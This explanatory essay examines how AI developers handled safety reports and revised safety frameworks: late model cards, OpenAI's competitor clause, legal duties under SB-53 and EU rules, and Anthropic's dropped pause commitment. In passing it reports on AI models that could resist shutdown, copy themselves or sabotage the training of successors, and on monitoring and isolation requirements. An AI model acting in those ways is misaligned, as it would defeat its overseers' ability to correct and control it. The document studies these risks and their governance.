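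xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a report, so either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date. The results were serious. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI described the model's biology capabilities as its "area of highest concern" and said it had installed filters to block help with biological weapons.

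For at least six weeks, people outside xAI had no public account of these capabilities or of the filters. The card can't fully make up for the delay, because it covers the versions available in August. Soon after launch, xAI found Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and changed the model's standing instructions. In the card, xAI credited such instructions with much of the improvement in Grok's behaviour, so the results don't show how safe the model was in July.

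### Who decides what the labels mean

The companies decided for themselves whether their promises applied. Google could say that a model it called "experimental" or a "preview" had not been fully released. OpenAI could acknowledge that it had released GPT-4.1 but deny that it owed a report, because it said the model was not "frontier".

A separate category for experimental models makes sense only if access is limited. A developer that gives an unfinished model to a few hundred volunteers may find faults it can fix, and a full report on every such version would waste its staff's time. Google had also used the "experimental" label for Bard in 2023. The experimental and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar enough that Google did not measure their performance separately in April. The benchmark scores in the preview's model card came from the experimental version of 25 March.

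"Frontier" is harder to define because it is relative. As the best models improve, a model has to be more capable to count as frontier. A company could eventually release a model far stronger than any that existed when it made its promise, and not have to publish a report because it also sells a better one. This is reasonable if the only concern is the danger a release adds to what is already available, but the capability thresholds in the companies' frameworks are mostly absolute. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a more capable model comes out.

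Google narrowed its promise in another way by saying it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family". Bankston warned that this might leave out versions later adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, after Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher infers that Deep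 Think had already been running on the new model. The timing lends some support to this, but more reasoning time alone can also raise a model's score substantially, and only Google knows which model Deep Think was using.

### Why a cheap promise slipped

Bankston said Google's model card might be thin because the company had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full launch.

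If the tests were unfinished, Google would have had to delay its best model to keep its promise. Google said it had tested the model before release, but it did not say every dangerous-capability test was complete. Its wish to reach more people "asap" is direct evidence that it was in a hurry. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said the pressure on companies to be first was "more prevalent than it used to be". The short tests of o3 that April suggest OpenAI felt this pressure too. Still, no public document or named employee links the missing Gemini report to a rival's launch.

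Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the missing reports. The White House and Seoul commitments both let companies withhold dangerous details, and the Seoul commitments also protected sensitive commercial information. Google did not publicly rely on either exception, and it released the missing results twelve days after the first model card. Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for Google's long silence about outside testers. xAI may have had more reason to keep quiet, given its biology results and the scandal over Grok's antisemitism, but it eventually published those results too.

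The change of US administration made it less risky for developers to publish safety reports late. After taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and in Paris that February his vice president, JD Vance, put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Britain also delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the new administration. The White House commitments had not expired, but the administration that obtained them had left office and could no longer ask companies about them.

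The timing fits, since all of these lapses came after January 2025. OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February and published its system card 22 days late. But politics cannot explain why OpenAI published a card for o3 on the day of its release and none for GPT-4.1, released two days earlier. The most plausible account is that the companies were in a hurry, the people who ran the tests had other work to do besides the reports, and nobody with any power would punish a delay. In July 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, raised a related concern that competition appeared to be leading companies to neglect safety or define it too narrowly (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*).

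A fixed deadline would have removed much of the ambiguity, though it did not have to be launch day. Staff who must publish on the day of release may rush the tests or write less. A company could reasonably promise a summary at launch and the full results within a month. Google instead explained its timetable only after people noticed that the report was missing.

### The legal duties since 2026

California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a deadline, which the voluntary promises lacked. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must generally describe what kind of material they removed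 and why.

The law also replaces the companies' own definitions of "frontier" with a threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used to train the model, including later fine-tuning. A developer can no longer avoid the duty by pointing to a better model that it also sells. But outsiders usually cannot check how much computing power a developer used, and the term "substantially modified" is open to disputes like the one over Deep Think. The law exempts releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate a model. Google might have claimed this exemption for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it said it wanted users' feedback, but the claim would be hard to defend for a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

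Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. European law may have influenced when xAI published its Grok 4 card, though xAI gave no reason for the timing. The card covers versions available to customers "including in the EU" and is dated less than three weeks after new duties for developers began there on 2 August 2025.

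Neither set of rules assigns an outside body to confirm a company's test results before a launch. Gallagher argues that the laws let companies write and check their own safety frameworks, and that SB-53's $1 million fines mean little to a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, which could remove these fines.

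Companies can also meet a duty to publish without telling readers much about safety. xAI has continued to issue model cards. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the refusal test xAI built for Grok 4. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that the document's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities so that readers know where the model is most useful. Under the White House text, companies were to publish such information alongside the safety evaluations.

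Much therefore still depends on the people who write the reports. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The delays to GPT-6 Astra that year support OpenAI's reply. But Robinson knew better than almost anyone outside the company's leadership how OpenAI turned its test results into public reports, and he made his criticism nine months after the California law made such reports compulsory.

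## Revised safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Test results in a safety report mean little without a threshold to compare them with, and companies set those thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all revised theirs in 2025. A revision can correct a rule based on experience, make a promise vaguer, or make it depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's revision did all three, and it is the easiest to study because both versions are public and OpenAI explained many of the changes.

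OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April, the day before the company released o3. It replaced the December 2023 version, in which OpenAI (2023) called its risk levels "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
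| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A risk score of medium or below after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A risk score of high or below after safeguards | For Critical models, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Model versions to test | Base models and versions fine-tuned for misuse, then the model with its safeguards | A version of the release candidate that almost never refuses, with the best available tools |
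| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same |

### Corrections

Under its 2023 release rule, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model before and after adding safeguards, and to release it only if the second score was medium or below. A low second score was weak evidence that a model was safe because, as the o3 tests showed, a model's refusals do not indicate what a determined user could get out of it.

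In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and separated the two questions. Staff now write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do without its safeguards. If it crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work. That evidence can include things a repeated test would miss, such as how quickly the company detects and bans abusive users.

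OpenAI also made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which testers could hardly ever have shown. In 2025 OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, partly because it had built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that these attacks fell far short of covering all software. Under both versions, a model could also reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

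OpenAI also improved its framework by adopting a fixed baseline. It now measures a model's help with biological weapons against what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A baseline that included the latest tools would rise with every new chatbot, so no model would ever seem to add much.

The new version also pays more attention to harm caused by the model itself rather than by its users. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI's own staff can use it on a large scale. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers this much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate.

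### Vaguer promises

The same commentary criticises OpenAI for not saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI gives many examples of possible safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. The old "medium" limit also needed judgement, but it came with a written description of how much risk could remain after safeguards. For biological weapons, a medium model could help experts, but not people with only basic training, make a known weapon. The new wording, "sufficiently minimize", has no such description. OpenAI explained that it had dropped the low and medium levels because they were not "operationally involved" in its work, even though medium had been the limit for release.

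Some thresholds became harder to reach. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model counted as Critical if it could help even someone with no training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI removed that criterion in 2025, so such a model now counts only as High, and OpenAI can continue developing it.

OpenAI also changed its critical threshold for AI research. In 2023, a model met it if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. The 2025 threshold requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator, so a company that relied on it would not learn that it had crossed the threshold until some months afterwards.

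OpenAI moved several other dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, into new "research categories". It promises to study these but sets no thresholds. It says nobody yet understands these risks well enough to measure them rigorously. That is plausible, but in 2023 OpenAI promised not to continue developing a model that could survive and replicate by itself unless safeguards reduced the risk.

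OpenAI's testing requirements became more flexible. The 2023 version of its framework required new tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, using versions of the model fine-tuned for misuse. The 2025 version drops this trigger and mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights OpenAI will release, since outsiders could then fine-tune them. Every model covered by the framework gets automated tests, and slower work such as laboratory studies is done when the Safety Advisory Group requests it. OpenAI argued that it now released models too often for any other approach to be practical.

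The chief executive makes the final decision in both versions, and can do so without waiting for the advisory group. But under the 2023 version, the board was to get a monthly report and the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask". The new version drops both guarantees and instead gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports. This is a step backwards, given Helen Toner's account of having to ask for the joint safety board's paperwork.

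OpenAI had also promised that independent auditors would check its test results. It now promises outside evaluations if it considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible".

Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes to their frameworks, and OpenAI published one. It lists twelve changes, including some that critics were bound to dislike, such as giving less priority to safety drills. But it omits the monthly reports, the auditors, the compute trigger and the missing route to Critical in biology, which a reader can find only by comparing the two versions of the framework.

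### Persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI treated mass persuasion as a potential catastrophe. It would rate a model's risk as "high" if the model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", because it could dramatically affect elections. It would rate the risk as "critical" if the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which OpenAI wrote would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nations.

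No model was publicly known to have come close to the critical level, but OpenAI rated o3-mini as medium for persuasion in early 2025, one level below the score that would have blocked its release. In April, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company would rely on other measures, such as investigating influence operations and banning political campaigns and lobbyists from using its products for their work.

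This has some merit. A laboratory test of how far a chatbot shifts opinions is weak evidence of what would happen in an election, which also depends on who sees the messages and whether they trust the source. Persuasiveness is also not always harmful. Fortune (2025) cited research from Cornell University and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

Fortune reported criticism that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation voluntary when it used to be mandatory. A test before release gives the company a chance to hold the model back, whereas investigators can find an influence operation only once it has begun. A model that swung a national election might also kill nobody and do no measurable economic damage, in which case it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even though OpenAI had given this danger as its reason for tracking persuasion.

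In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework puts harmful manipulation, including election interference, back on the company's list of risks and names it as one of four systemic risks. But OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

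### The competitor clause

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no exception for rivals' behaviour. The 2025 version has one, similar to the escape clause that the Carnegie Endowment had suggested. Anthropic's policy also includes an exception for competitors' behaviour.

OpenAI's clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The clause is broader than OpenAI's summary in its announcement, which mentions only a release. Once OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has done this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

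Suppose, for example, that OpenAI sells a model that has reached the High capability threshold in biology. Customers must prove their identity before using it for advanced biology. When skilled testers make 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, 5 succeed. A rival then releases an equally capable model without identity checks, and 400 of the same 1,000 attempts succeed. Biologists start switching to the rival's model, which is less trouble to use. OpenAI considers dropping its identity checks and loosening its filters, which would let 50 of the attempts succeed.

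1. OpenAI confirms the facts. It can do this by buying access to the rival's model and testing it. If the rival had built the model but not released it, OpenAI would have to rely on what the rival disclosed or on rumour.
2. OpenAI estimates the effect on overall risk. If everyone who wants help with a weapon can already get it from the rival, looser filters at OpenAI add little danger. If the rival bans suspicious customers, they could turn to OpenAI, and the danger would grow.
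3. OpenAI compares the safeguards. It passes easily, with 50 successes against 400. It would also pass with 390.
4. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.
5. OpenAI announces that it has made an adjustment, and shares information, such as its test results, to show that it is still more careful than the rival.

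OpenAI would not have to publish its evidence about the rival or its estimate of the overall risk, and no outsider would have to agree with either. It could announce the change on the day it took effect. If the rival later improved its filters so that only 20 attempts succeeded, OpenAI would no longer meet the condition that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's. But the clause sets no deadline for noticing this or for restoring the old safeguards.

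The best argument for the clause is that strict safeguards protect few people if the same dangerous help is freely available elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom". That commitment stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company but lets it come very close. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together. In the example, a third company with the same clause could weaken its safeguards after OpenAI did, and both could still truthfully say they were safer than the least careful company.

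OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Read literally, this means a careless release by a rival could make weaker safeguards seem sufficient without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause, and so without any public acknowledgement. The capability thresholds are less exposed to competitors. For example, a rival's release cannot stop a model from counting as High in biology, because the model is compared with the tools available in 2021.

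### Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues were able to compare versions at two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, which both updated their frameworks during the study.

xAI provides the clearest example of a weakened commitment. In February 2025, it committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version of its framework, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. Outsiders can spot gaps in the company's reasoning by reading an unredacted report, but they can't find out whether the safeguards work without attacking them. Outside tests would have been especially useful that month, given the biology results in the Grok 4 model card.

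xAI's framework does have strengths. Stelling and colleagues gave it a fairly high mark for protecting employees who report violations, including those who go to government agencies about an imminent threat to the public.

Google DeepMind's framework was already loose about pausing. Stelling and colleagues also criticise it for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, whereas OpenAI's framework specifies who can stop a release. However, in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

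A company can weaken its published framework without becoming less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that it might improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, or drop a commitment because it proved badly designed. xAI may have continued inviting outsiders to attack its filters after August 2025, but it no longer promised to and did not explain why.

### OpenAI's framework in 2026

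Astra approached the Critical level under OpenAI's 2025 framework. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a "Critical standard", but did not contain that standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued the rest. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the new rules, which covered isolation, monitoring and alignment, and promised to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, still using the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical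 and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI can reasonably say that it followed the rule, because it stopped the riskier work and specified new safeguards before resuming it. But it wrote the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding whether it had met that standard, and it had a model waiting for release. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used the framework to predict which work would stop or what would allow it to restart. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by the competitor clause.

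The other event behind the promised revision was the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. If-then commitments have the same weakness, since a company that recognises a capability late will also apply the safeguards late. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, which is misleading because the 2025 revision had already changed the levels, the release rule and the cybersecurity threshold that Astra crossed.

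OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force in early December 2026, although OpenAI published a new account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November. The framework now operates alongside the legal document from May. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the May document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. But OpenAI has designated the May document as its official framework under California law, so breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would probably not bring a fine.

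## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, centred on a promise to pause if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In a 2023 statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy, which it was adopting unilaterally. It dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026, largely because its competitors might not pause too. Anthropic has published every version of the policy and a log of changes, so outsiders can follow how the promise weakened.

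### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. A model at ASL-1, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. It could sometimes give information about weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to write the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model.

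Each level had two sets of safeguards. The first protected the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic had to have it ready before training a model at that level. For ASL-3, these safeguards had to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and prevent states from stealing them without significant expense. The second set covered the model's use. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get catastrophically dangerous help from it.

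Anthropic planned to test its models early enough to stop before they became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would give a warning at 10 units, a sixth of that amount. It planned to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that passed at 9 units would next be tested at 36, above the warning level but well below the dangerous one.

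If a test indicated danger and the safeguards against theft were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, it could resume after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put that level's protections in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and told readers to expect "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

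The policy's one exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

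Anthropic could still amend the policy, but its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small.

### Changes before Claude Opus 4

The exception, which in 2023 had concerned a rogue state, became much wider in October 2024. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the rival's actions had to pose a risk to the world serious enough that Anthropic would add little to it. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading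 the American government to regulate.

Most of the other changes in version 2.0 look like corrections. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its update log that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. It extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet predict capabilities precisely enough to know whether a buffer was the right size. One change did loosen the policy. Early signs of self-replication, which would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards under the original version, now triggered only further tests and faster preparation.

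In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, in version 2.1 of its policy. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It had added some higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, but had not settled what protections such models would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, seven weeks after dropping the promise.

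The last change before that release came eight days earlier, on 14 May, when Anthropic amended a footnote on which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic's reasoning was sensible, but it would have been just as good a year earlier. The danger at this level was that many people with little training would get help with biological weapons, and they were more likely to get it by tricking the public chatbot than from an employee who stole the weights. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later gave a more practical explanation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that some people had understood the standard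 to cover sophisticated employees with access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic published the change before the release, so it openly revised the rule rather than breaking it, but it did so when the rule was about to apply for the first time.

Anthropic retained its main promise throughout. In version 2.1, it still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

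### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risks low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to carrying out the second list alone.

| If models can… | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
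| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier ones | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security that can resist most state-backed thieves |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that models will not do this |
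| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue security research, keep records of all critical development work, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that even leading states and the developer's own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back future models until it had stronger safeguards, but it did not lower any safeguard it already had. As Williams and Freund point out, it also reversed the default. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors were careless, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

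Anthropic still promises to pause in two cases. If it has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it makes a strong safety case or loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a strong safety case, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both conditions require Anthropic to know what its rivals are building in private. Karnofsky acknowledges that this is very hard, and rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as fairly low.

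The new version also requires two kinds of document. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the danger from its released models and from some it uses only internally, and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the risk from rivals' models is a major factor in that decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals and target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it will publicly grade its own progress.

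### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic wrote the 2023 policy, it expected to recognise when a model crossed each threshold, add safeguards, and use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to do the same. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had instead encountered a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic could add safeguards early in response to its own doubts, but those doubts gave it little basis for persuading others to act.

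Its second reason was slow government action. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, but Anthropic saw little interest in safety from the US federal government, which had shifted its emphasis to competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky added that no law had come close to requiring a pause or any specific, ambitious safeguard.

The higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without stopping development,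 perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 so that its requirements were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's most contested argument against pausing alone was that doing so could leave the world less safe. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky thought that in the political climate of early 2026 a lone pause would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals recruit and raise money.

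Karnofsky also said that under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced a very damaging pause. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call. This admission goes against the company's interest and comes from the person who led work on the policy, so it deserves a lot of weight. It is good evidence that a commitment to pause can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger the pause.

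It only partly supports the rewrite, though. If the consequences of a test result put pressure on the people judging it, a company can remove the consequences or have someone else judge the result. Anthropic mostly did the first. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a model capable of automating research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not assess its conclusions. Williams and Freund conclude that for now the company will be judging its own work. Karnofsky wants regular outside reviews and said one was already under way, but he considered them too experimental to promise, partly because suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and may be an important source of donations to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

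### Whether one company should stop alone

The benefit of one developer pausing depends on how close its rivals are. If two developers are level and one stops for six months, the other still reaches the dangerous capability on the same day, so the world gains little. If the developer that stops is a year ahead, the capability arrives six months later and the developer keeps half its lead. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead fits this reasoning. The argument for dropping the general promise is therefore strongest in a close race, and Karnofsky believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

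Mowshowitz accepts that a rigid pause might not have made sense, but thinks the new position goes too far. The 2024 clause applied only if a rival had reached the threshold or was about to, and if Anthropic's own contribution to the danger was small. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross the threshold first, when its contribution may be large. He expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the risk.

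Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The 2024 clause would have covered that situation. Karnofsky did not think that waiting to invoke the clause would have been obviously wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans in the meantime, and because a last-minute exit would have taught other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

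These are good reasons to plan ahead, but Anthropic gave up a useful warning signal. To invoke the clause, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger when it lowered its safeguards. It can now make a similar admission in a Risk Report, but few people outside the field are likely to notice one. Chris Painter of METR, who liked the emphasis on public reporting, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger grows without any single moment that sets off alarms.

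Williams and Freund first reacted quite negatively to version 3.0, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on a closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and decided that honesty about this was better than a promise it would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company published in a structured way. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports, and thought Anthropic could have made some easy-to-keep promises unconditionally, such as a minimum level of staffing for its Roadmap goals.

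On regulation, they argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it much harder. That criticism was fair in early 2026 but has since lost some force. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and in November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

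### Who had thought the pause was binding

Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making a commitment it could not back out of, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Its supporters had promoted the commitment heavily. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay in favour of such policies, described a future in which laboratories would "get blocked on scaling" until they understood their models' inner workings well enough to show the models were safe.

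In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled them saying he should "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable" to it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers.

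Habryka's recollections are of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0, partly confirms them. Thomas wrote that the original text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's reply out of context. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

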